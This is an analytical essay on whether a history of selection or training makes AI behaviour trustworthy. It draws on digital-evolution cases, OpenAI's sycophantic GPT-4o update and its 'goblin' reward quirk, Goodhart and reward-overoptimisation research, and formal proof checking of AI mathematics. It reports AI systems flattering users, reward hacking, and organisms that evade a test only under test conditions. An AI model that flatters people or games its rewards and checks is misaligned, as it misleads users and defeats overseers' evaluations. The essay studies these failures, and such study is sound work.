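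The normative reading has a problem here too. Insecure code is the correct output by the standard of the fine-tuning alone, but earlier stages of training favoured secure code. The history of selection does not determine which stage should set the standard. As with the swapped labels, that depends only on what people want from the model.

Developers who don't know which of their training examples are bad cannot guess which cues to test. Measuring a model's internal activity may help. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model scored zero on their misalignment test. Dubiński and colleagues found misconduct with 5% insecure code, but only when the question contained the programming cue.

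## Digital organisms and a flattering chatbot, where selection favoured the wrong behaviour

The argument from selection depends on the assumption that whatever survives selection works. Reward hacking already casts doubt on this, because models learned to cheat from the rewards they were given. Researchers who breed simulated creatures have run into the same problem for decades, since long before language models. Their experiments make it easy to see what went wrong, because they usually select creatures by a single number.

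In digital evolution, a program copies simulated organisms with random changes, scores each one, and lets the high scorers leave more offspring. The scoring rule, called a fitness function, is a proxy for what the researcher wants. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results. They chose the best from 90 submissions, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often. But they think the most common surprise in their field is that researchers select for something other than what they intended.

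### Creatures that scored well by falling over

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, each controlled by a small neural network. He wanted them to move across the ground, so he scored each creature by its average speed during a life of ten simulated seconds. Their bodies could evolve as well as their movements, and the creatures became tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. Some somersaulted to keep going. Sims solved the problem by giving each creature time to collapse before scoring began.

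Peter Krcah later tried to breed creatures that jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally also tall towers that scored well without moving. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground, which a motionless tower could not improve. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. By this measure, jumping had improved nearly tenfold, and Krcah discovered the trick only when he watched the creatures move.

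The behaviour was real, since the creatures did reach those speeds and heights in the simulation, but nobody intended it. Falling raised the score directly, so it was not a by-product. More generations of the same selection would only have produced creatures that were better at falling.

### Organisms that stopped copying themselves during the test

Charles Ofria had a similar problem with a test meant to remove a trait. His organisms were small programs that copied themselves and ran faster if they performed certain tasks. He wanted to stop them from getting faster so that he could study how they coped with harmful mutations. After every mutation, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

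Copying rates stayed constant at first, then started to rise. Ofria eventually realised that he was using the same inputs in every test. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the test never registered their higher speed.

Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because some organisms performed the tasks only part of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still copy itself faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and eliminating any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

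Ofria's first test, like Anthropic's safety training on chat prompts, removed the unwanted behaviour only under the test conditions. His organisms were far too simple to intend deception, but selection produced the same effect because it favoured whichever organisms passed the test.

Selection can fail to remove a trait even in the right conditions. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that evolved to secrete a substance that helped their neighbours. When researchers made secretion more harmful to the fitness of the organisms that did it, most populations soon lost the trait, but some consistently kept it. In those populations, the genes for secretion often overlapped with genes essential to metabolism, so a mutation that removed the secretion genes was likely to damage the metabolic ones too.

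### Good solutions that nobody expected

Selection can also find valid solutions that researchers think are impossible. One team evolved gaits for a six-legged robot so that it could keep moving after damage. They looked for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot could not walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but evolution produced a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

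In another experiment, Babak Hodjat's team evolved a set of rules for choosing which input signal to pass on. The result seemed to have too few rules to work, so the team suspected a fault in the scoring. They tested the rules on every possible case, and every answer was right. The solution needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated them.

Adrian Thompson's case is less clear. He evolved an electronic circuit to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and depended on quirks of the individual chip he used. Like GPT-4's decoding of familiar ciphers, it was correct under the conditions in which it had been selected.

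The same kind of process produced the elbow-walking robot and the falling creatures, and both scored well. Researchers found out which was useful by watching the behaviour and comparing it with what they had wanted, because the history of selection does not show this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Selection by users' approval caused a similar failure in a commercial product. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

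OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, gives the simpler explanation that the company had put too much weight on short-term feedback. The two accounts are compatible, but neither describes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so although the ratings signal is a plausible cause, we don't know how much it contributed.

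Before the release, the model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not name sycophancy as a problem, and none of OpenAI's tests measured it. OpenAI decided to go with the users' reactions over the experts' impressions.

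By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial was a weak check because it relied on much the same information as the training. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in a trial too.

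### How approval selects for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training on people's preferences can make a model more sycophantic. In their idealised version of this training, an answer with probability p and reward r ends up with probability

p′ = p · e^(βr) / Z,

where β is the strength of selection and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

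Stronger selection (a higher β) makes whichever behaviour the reward favours more common. Suppose a user states a false belief and 20% of the model's possible answers agree with it. If every agreeing answer earns one point more than every correcting answer, the share that agrees rises to 40% at β = 1 and 83% at β = 3. If agreeing answers earn one point less, the share falls to 8% at β = 1 and 1% at β = 3.

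To see which tendency real rewards favour, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and scored agreeing and correcting replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As they increased the number of replies, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others. The percentage may not apply to ordinary use, because the researchers had told a model to write the agreeing and correcting replies.

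### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI traced a later quirk, ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "goblin", more precisely. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. When it became more common still with GPT-5.4, the company found that most uses were in responses to users who had chosen an optional "Nerdy" personality. This setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of the word, which works out at about 78 times as many per response as in the rest.

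The company then compared outputs from the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" and "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs with these words, which nobody had intended.

OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses with and without it. The reward had selected for goblins within that personality, and their spread to other responses was a by-product, like the broad misconduct that followed fine-tuning on insecure code. Later training may have reinforced them, because many of the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 contained goblins and gremlins.

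OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and also had the habit, so the company added an instruction to suppress it in Codex, its coding tool. This is OpenAI's account of its own system, but the evidence is unusually specific, partly because a word like "goblin" is easy to count and much easier to detect than excessive agreement.

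### How often a good score hides harm

Researchers often explain such failures by Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, gives a formula for how often a trait can score well and still do harm. Each trait has a score a and a true value v, both normally distributed around zero, with correlation r. The share of traits with a good score and a harmful effect is

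P(a > 0 and v < 0) = 1/4 − arcsin(r)/(2π).

To see why, write v = X and a = rX + √(1 − r²)·Y, where X and Y are independent normal variables with the same spread. On a plot of X against Y, points are equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The harmful traits that score well fill a wedge with an angle of arccos(r). At r = 0.8 the angle is 36.9°, or 10.2% of a full circle. Half of all traits score above zero, so about 20% of those that score well are harmful.

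| Correlation r | Harmful and scoring well, share of all traits | Share of traits that score well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.8 | 10.2% | 20.5% |
| 0.95 | 5.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.99 | 2.3% | 4.5% |

The formula describes the traits before selection begins. Eicher then simulated populations of models, each with a fixed number of traits, in which models with higher scores left more copies. In the simplest version, stronger selection made the population settle sooner but hardly changed the final share of traits that both scored well and did harm, which stayed between 19.0% and 21.4%. Without mutation, selection could only choose among the sets of traits present at the start.

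Selection could even increase the share of traits that scored well but did harm. When score and value were unrelated, these made up 34.7% of the final traits, compared with 25% in the formula. Selection had presumably removed low-scoring traits, whether harmful or not, so high-scoring traits made up more of those that remained. In a later version with mutation and a distinct group of harmful, high-scoring traits, the strongest selection produced much higher scores than it did without mutation. But the average true value fell slightly as selection got stronger, from −0.058 to −0.083.

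This single-author simulation assumes that traits act independently and that their values simply add up. It illustrates how selection on a proxy can fail, but it is not evidence of how often real models fail.

### When harder selection makes things worse

The normal distribution cannot explain Krcah's pole creatures, which had some of the highest scores of all. Under that distribution, the higher a trait scores, the less likely it is to be harmful. With a correlation of 0.8, a trait that scores one standard deviation above average has a 9% chance of being harmful, and one that scores two above has a 0.4% chance.

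*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results in which the effect of harder selection depends on how often extreme values occur in the true value and in the proxy's error. If extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, harder selection keeps helping. As extreme errors become relatively more common, harder selection becomes useless and eventually harmful.

Suppose one design in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring and gets a score that no other design can reach. A researcher who picks the best of 100 designs has a 1% chance of picking one that exploits the flaw. With 100,000 designs, this is almost certain, so the more thorough search gives the worse result.

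*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a recent case in which selection was useless rather than harmful. The researchers trained a model for legal reasoning with a proxy reward based on surface features of its answers. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero.

### Better proxies and changing tests

One reply is that people can replace a bad proxy. Sims and Ofria both solved the problem by changing their procedures. Boudry and Friederich offer a philosophical version of this reply in *The Selfish Machine?*, which argues against the claim that natural selection will make advanced AI systems selfish. They compare AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, in which people with foresight choose the criteria and can select for traits such as docility. They concede that AI systems which reproduced without human supervision could become dangerous.

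The comparison with breeding is good, but it depends on breeders noticing which traits they are favouring. OpenAI's training selected for sycophancy even though its published guidelines already discouraged it. But the company recognised the problem within days and reversed the update, which natural selection could not have done.

There is also experimental evidence for the reply. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper with that title, a large "gold" model plays the part of human judges, and a smaller proxy model learns to predict its judgements. If researchers retrain the proxy on fresh judgements over k rounds, the gold score is

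R = d(A − B log d + B log k),

where d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and A and B are constants. With one round (k = 1), the gold score rises, reaches a peak and then falls as the model exploits the proxy. With k rounds, the formula puts the peak k times as far out and makes it k times as high.

This is too optimistic, because the formula for several rounds rests on simplifying assumptions and, according to the paper, will probably fail when k is large. Retraining also leaves A unchanged, so it doesn't remove the ordinary losses from selecting on an imperfect measure. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers found the same rise and fall in training methods without a separate reward model.

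*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of retraining. After one round, the gold score fell below zero when training moved the model far from its starting point, but after four rounds it stayed positive. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some exploitation of the proxy remained. Pooling the judgements from every round and restarting from the original model each time worked best. Models that continued from the previous round could not recover once they had exploited a bad proxy too far, so a better test does not necessarily undo the behaviour that a worse one selected.

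These experiments used small models and treated the gold model's judgements as correct by definition, whereas people's thumbs-up ratings can be wrong. If people prefer flattery, a proxy trained on fresh ratings will reward it too. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. But the method depends on reliably detecting such agreement, and they have not yet tested it in training.

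Eicher also simulated better evaluation. On its own, changing the tests lowered the average true value by 0.060. When the correlation between score and value was gradually improved, the share of traits that scored well but were harmful fell by 4.4 percentage points, but the models' scores also fell. Combining both measures with mutation cut that share by 8.7 points and raised the average true value by 0.122, without significantly changing scores. He did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether the changing tests contributed to this result.

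### Whose standard of success

On the empirical reading, these cases narrow the argument. Selection produced creatures that very reliably scored well for speed by falling over, but it could not make the score match what Sims wanted. The useful warnings came from information that the scores left out, such as the sight of a creature falling or an expert's sense that a chatbot was slightly off. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before deployment and to block releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

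On the normative reading, a history of selection sets the standard, so Sims's creatures were supposed to fall over, and one that walked slowly instead would have been defective. A defender could accept this odd result and say that falling met the standard set by selection but not Sims's own. Anyone deciding whether to trust such a system would still need to know whether it meets Sims's standard.

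## Program search and formal proof, where outputs are checked one by one

Selection changed Sims's creatures and training changed GPT-4o, so scoring affected what each system did next. A developer can also test each output and keep only those that pass, without changing the model. If the test never makes a mistake, every answer that passes is right, even if the model gets nine problems in ten wrong.

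Reinforcement learning from correct answers uses a test of the model's outputs to change the model, but someone who only wants an answer can check the outputs and leave the model as it is. Mathematics is the best place to see how well this works, because some of its checks are close to perfect.

### How AlphaEvolve searches for programs

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, introduced a Google DeepMind system that combines selection with checking. It works in a loop:

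1. A person describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and gives it a score.
2. The system takes some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt for a language model.
3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
5. The best working programs join the pool, and the loop returns to step 2.

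According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system also preserves some diversity in the pool, for example in program length. Selection acts only on the programs. The language model supplies the variation, and its parameters stay the same throughout.

DeepMind's earlier system FunSearch (2023) worked in much the same way, but it evolved only a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and used millions of samples from small language models. AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models.

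AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The textbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4-by-4 matrices. *AlphaEvolve* reports a method that needs only 48 when the entries are complex numbers. The method also works on blocks of a larger matrix, so the reduction grows with each round. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six rounds take about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

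Nobody has to trust AlphaEvolve to accept this. Each of the 48 products multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the products. If u, v and w are the weights, the method is correct exactly when

Σᵣ uᵣ(i) vᵣ(j) wᵣ(k) = T(i, j, k), with r running from 1 to 48,

where T(i, j, k) is 1 if the textbook method adds the product of entries i and j to entry k of the answer, and 0 otherwise. There are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 such equations, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. If they hold, the method works, whether it came from evolution, a lucky guess or Strassen.

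### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known result on most of them, improved on it in several, and fell short on others. They add that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements, and that the system sometimes struggles when a problem has no smooth score to optimise.

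In most of this work, each evolving program was a search procedure that had a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, rather than a program that wrote down a solution directly. Programs that searched broadly tended to win early on, and those that made fine adjustments won later. Nobody designed this division of labour, but the scoring selected for it by favouring whatever helped at each stage. The winning programs are often hard to interpret, but the mathematical objects they find are well defined, so people can study and check them separately.

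That check is only as reliable as the evaluator. Suppose a problem asks for a function that is positive everywhere, and the evaluator tests it at 1,000 points. A function that dips below zero between those points will pass, and if the dip improves the score, evolution will favour it, as it favoured Krcah's creatures with the long poles. A mathematician can fix this more easily than Krcah could, by using the quick test to guide the search and a rigorous one to decide whether to accept the final result. Flaws in the quick test then waste computing time but don't produce a false theorem.

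The work needed to build a good evaluator seems to vary a lot. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to find the constraints that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

An evaluator also can't test infinitely many cases. In one mode, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that would solve a problem for every whole number n, but they could score it only on a range of values. A construction that worked for all of those values might still fail for others. For the finite field Kakeya problem, a second AI system proved that AlphaEvolve's general construction was correct, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean.

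### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A user writes a statement and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and what has already been proved. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from those axioms, barring a bug in the kernel. Lean lets people mark a missing step with the word "sorry", but anyone can search for these marks.

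The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, the natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0 when both are natural numbers. Someone who declares a and b as natural numbers can therefore write a valid proof that a − b is never negative, and the kernel will accept it, even though the claim is false for ordinary subtraction.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. It published a written proof and a Lean version, but the result is disputed. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) says outsiders would need to confirm that the Lean code compiles on a clean machine, that its imports and axioms are acceptable, and that its statements match the prize problem. The paper reports finding no announcement of such an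 audit by 20 September.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the written proof with the Lean version and found that they differ. One lemma in the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result is weaker because it needs five. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say they are not claiming that the written proof is wrong.

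In a simpler example, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. Asked to turn this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was sound, but the written proof was still wrong.

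So a Lean proof shows that a theorem is correct, not that the accompanying paper is, which matters to mathematicians who want to reuse the paper's lemmas. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does accurately reflect a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation from mathematical prose into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This matters less to a mathematician who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, because the result covers every possible text and the mathematician has to understand only one formal statement and its definitions. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites an analysis of another release of AI-written results in which the statements a person had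 to audit were a small fraction of the proof the kernel had checked.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and major progress towards the Riemann hypothesis. Another is a faster way to multiply very large matrices, but it doesn't improve on the 48 multiplications for 4-by-4 ones.

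About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October manuscripts have Lean versions, according to OpenAI notes quoted in *Studying proof data with proof theory*. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and says that some of the results without Lean versions could contain errors. In August, it had released Lean proofs of all ten results in a smaller collection, with no "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof), according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

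The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more. A sign error had broken an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on. The blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that none of the three had a Lean proof. It is unclear who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited its own audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

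Outside mathematicians have looked at only part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts in his field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Some of the papers are very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague could not understand a paper on one of his favourite problems.

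Errors of this kind can survive extensive checking by other means. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI tool for refereeing papers, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, though the main conclusions still held after revision. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated the repaired proof.

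### When the check lets mistakes through

The difference between Lean and a referee matters more than it might seem. Suppose a model's proofs are right with probability p, and a check passes every right proof but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of passed proofs that are right is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

| Wrong proofs that pass (f) | Model right 10% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
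|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 53% | 99% |
| 29% | 28% | 97% |

If the check never passes a wrong proof, the two models' accepted results are equally trustworthy, however the models were trained. If it passes some wrong proofs, trust also depends on the quality of the model and on whatever selection made it reliable. When the check passes 10% of wrong proofs, an accepted result from the worse model is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

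The argument from selection is therefore narrower but more defensible. It is wrong about the Lean-checked theorems, provided that the formal statements are right, although checking those proofs doesn't measure how reliably the model would prove other theorems. The argument has some force for the other 58% of OpenAI's main results, where trust depends on fallible reviewers and on how often the model is right. Outsiders can't estimate that rate well, because OpenAI published the results it considered significant and not the thousands of failed attempts. Sutherland has asked for the failures too. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, he also said that claims about a single agent solving these problems in one go should count as unverified until other people can run the model.

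Formal checking has to be practical as well as sound. The kernel needs little compute, but a person or program has to write the formal proof first. For Navier–Stokes, one model spent 88 hours on the proof and a second then formalized it in 17 hours, so the work is getting easier to automate. Formalization has not always kept up with new proofs, however. On 26 October OpenAI announced a result on another prize problem, about the Yang–Mills theory in physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

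### Tasks without a sound check

Most tasks that people give language models, such as reviewing research, have no automatic checker like Lean. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to see how many AI systems would catch. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Lean automatically rejects a proof with a missing step, but no rule specifies everything a psychology paper should contain. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system that caught many errors may also have flagged many things that were fine.

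Even in mathematics, a proof checker can't determine whether a proof explains anything or whether its theorem was worth proving. People who know the field have to judge that. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, searched 38 of OpenAI's 372 families for ideas that other mathematicians could reuse, and describes the judgements of novelty as provisional.

Software can be checked only partly. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried, and a formal proof shows only that it meets its specification, which may leave out something users need. For personal advice, the easiest check is whether people like the answer, but that is a proxy for good advice, and relying on it seems to have made ChatGPT flatter people.

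Sometimes a check is sound but comes too late, because discarding a bad output only works if nobody has acted on it yet. A forecast for 2035 is easy to check in 2035, but by then people may have acted on it. If an AI agent deletes files or sends money, its owner may find out within minutes that this was a mistake, but the agent has already done it.

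## Whether an answer can be right or wrong without a history of selection

Anyone who checks a model's answers one by one assumes that they can be right or wrong. On the normative reading of the argument from selection, they can be neither if selection never acted on the behaviour.

A language model trained only to predict text may well write that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, because many people have written it. Given what its words mean in English, the sentence is false whoever or whatever produces it. A person who believed it would be making a mistake, but it is less clear that the model is, because predicting text accurately sometimes means repeating a popular falsehood.

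### What hearts are for

A heart reliably pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. The selected-effects theory, which Millikan and Neander defend, explains this difference by the heart's history. Animals still have hearts because past hearts helped their ancestors survive and reproduce by pumping blood, not by making noise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* credits the first developed version of the idea to the philosopher Larry Wright. In 1976 he proposed that the function of X is Z if Z results from X being there, and X is there because it does Z. This definition is too broad. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip persists because it lets the current through, but letting current through is not its function. Neander's 1991 definition avoids the problem by requiring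 natural selection. On her account, the function of an organism's part is whatever such parts did to help the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, which caused natural selection to favour the genes for that part.

A part's function depends on what earlier parts of the same type did, so a part can have a function that it is unable to perform. For example, the pineal gland's function is to secrete melatonin. A gland that has stopped secreting it still has that function, so it is malfunctioning. The noise a heart makes has no function, so it cannot malfunction, although a faint heartbeat may be a sign that the heart is failing.

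The same holds for any pure by-product. If the broad misconduct that followed fine-tuning on insecure code was a by-product, then a model that praised Nazis was not malfunctioning by the standard of that training, even though its answer was objectionable.

Philosophers call functions normative only in the weak sense that something with a function can malfunction. This does not mean that anyone should want the function performed. A tapeworm's hooks have the function of holding on to its host's gut, but the host is better off if they fail.

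### From malfunction to misrepresentation

Teleosemantics applies this idea to the mind. It aims to explain what an internal state represents in terms of the function of that state or of the system that uses it.

The theory is partly a response to a problem about error. Suppose someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. If an internal state represented whatever caused it, the person's state would represent cats or crumpled paper, and the person would have made no mistake. But if the state's function is to respond to cats, the paper has triggered it wrongly, and it misrepresents the paper as a cat.

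However, it can be difficult to say what the function is. The philosopher Fred Dretske discussed ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets align with the Earth's field and guide the bacteria down to sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. The magnets have then misrepresented the direction of safety if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. Past selection favoured both functions, because the magnets guided the bacteria to the sediment by aligning with the field.

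### Whether learning is the right kind of selection

Natural selection has not acted on language models, so the theory applies to them only if training can also confer functions. Its supporters have reason to allow this anyway, because people learn most of what they believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters have not agreed on which processes can confer functions.

Justin Garson proposes a generalised theory in which items can acquire functions without reproducing, as long as some last longer than others in their population because of what they do. He applies it mainly to the brain. In a young animal, for example, several nerve fibres connect to the same muscle fibre, and all but one later withdraw. The connections compete without reproducing, and on Garson's view a surviving connection has the function of doing whatever helped it survive.

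One worry is that this gives functions to too many things. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but their hardness has no function. Garson answers that a trait can have a function only if the members of the population affect one another's chances of lasting, and rocks on a beach generally do not.

Justine Kingsbury takes a stricter view in "Learning and Selection" (2008). She starts from an account in which selection requires repeated cycles of variation, copying and interaction with an environment, and the interaction determines which variants get copied more. She concludes that some learning works like this but much does not. A rat that tries several levers and returns to the one that delivers food comes fairly close to selection. A person who reads once that Canberra is the capital of Australia learns this without trying alternatives. If Kingsbury is right, supporters of teleosemantics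 cannot assume that learned beliefs have functions.

Gradient descent probably fails her test, because it does not copy some rivals more than others, but Garson's theory could include part of what happens in training. In the networks that learned addition modulo 113, memorised answers and the rotation method were present at the same time, and training kept one at the expense of the other. That looks like competition within a population, although the population has only two members. There is a similar case for selection in reinforcement learning on mathematics, which compares 16 solutions and strengthens whatever produced the better ones. The case is weaker for an ability that gradient descent builds gradually, with no rival in the network.

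It would be strange if much depended on whether a network was produced by selection or by gradient descent. Whitelam and colleagues showed that, in a limiting case, blind mutation and testing follows the same average path as gradient descent. Two networks could therefore reach the same parameters by different methods, and under a strict theory of function, only one of them might have functions.

### What training might make a model's states about

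Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models have the history of selection that meaning requires. They ask whether a model's internal states can be about things in the world, or whether people merely interpret its outputs that way. Following mainstream theories of representation, they say that to be about something in the world, a state must carry information about it and have a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information.

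A model trained on text meets the first condition only indirectly, through the people who wrote the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that people depend on such indirect connections too. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it.

They rely mainly on fine-tuning for the second condition. When developers reward a model for factual accuracy, its success depends on how the world is, not only on how people write. Internal states that carry the right information lead to more accurate answers, so training preserves them. If such a state later contributes to the claim about the Great Wall, it has failed at its function, and the model has misrepresented the world.

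Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about models that have only had pre-training. In a 2026 post about the paper, they say "more tentatively" that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, most plausibly in formally constrained domains such as board games. Keeping track of the board would help a network predict legal moves.

The Othello experiments make even this example uncertain. Vafa and colleagues found that their network tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. The function of its states may therefore be to track which moves are legal, not where the pieces are. If so, a state that gets several squares wrong but allows the right moves is not in error. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more generally that the contents of a model's states may not match human concepts at all.

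### When truth becomes the standard

A state can represent the Great Wall without being a belief about it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, grant for the sake of argument that models represent the world, and ask whether truth is the standard for those representations. A person who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant can imagine being one without making a mistake, but would have a defective belief if they believed it.

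They argue that the states of a pre-trained model are not beliefs, even if the model has built a detailed picture of the world, because those states are judged by how well they help to predict text. If a simpler, false picture predicted the text better, it would meet that standard better. Like a toaster, such a model is "arational", meaning that the norms of rationality do not apply to it.

Fine-tuning can make truth the standard for a model's internal states by selecting them for their contribution to truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues think a camera feed, or training text that developers chose because it was true, might have the same effect. Text that just happened to be true would not, because the standard depends on what the states are supposed to do.

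The two papers differ somewhat on pre-trained models. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a few of these models' states may be about the world, while Hofweber and colleagues hold that even states about the world would not generally count as beliefs. Both papers rely mostly on fine-tuning.

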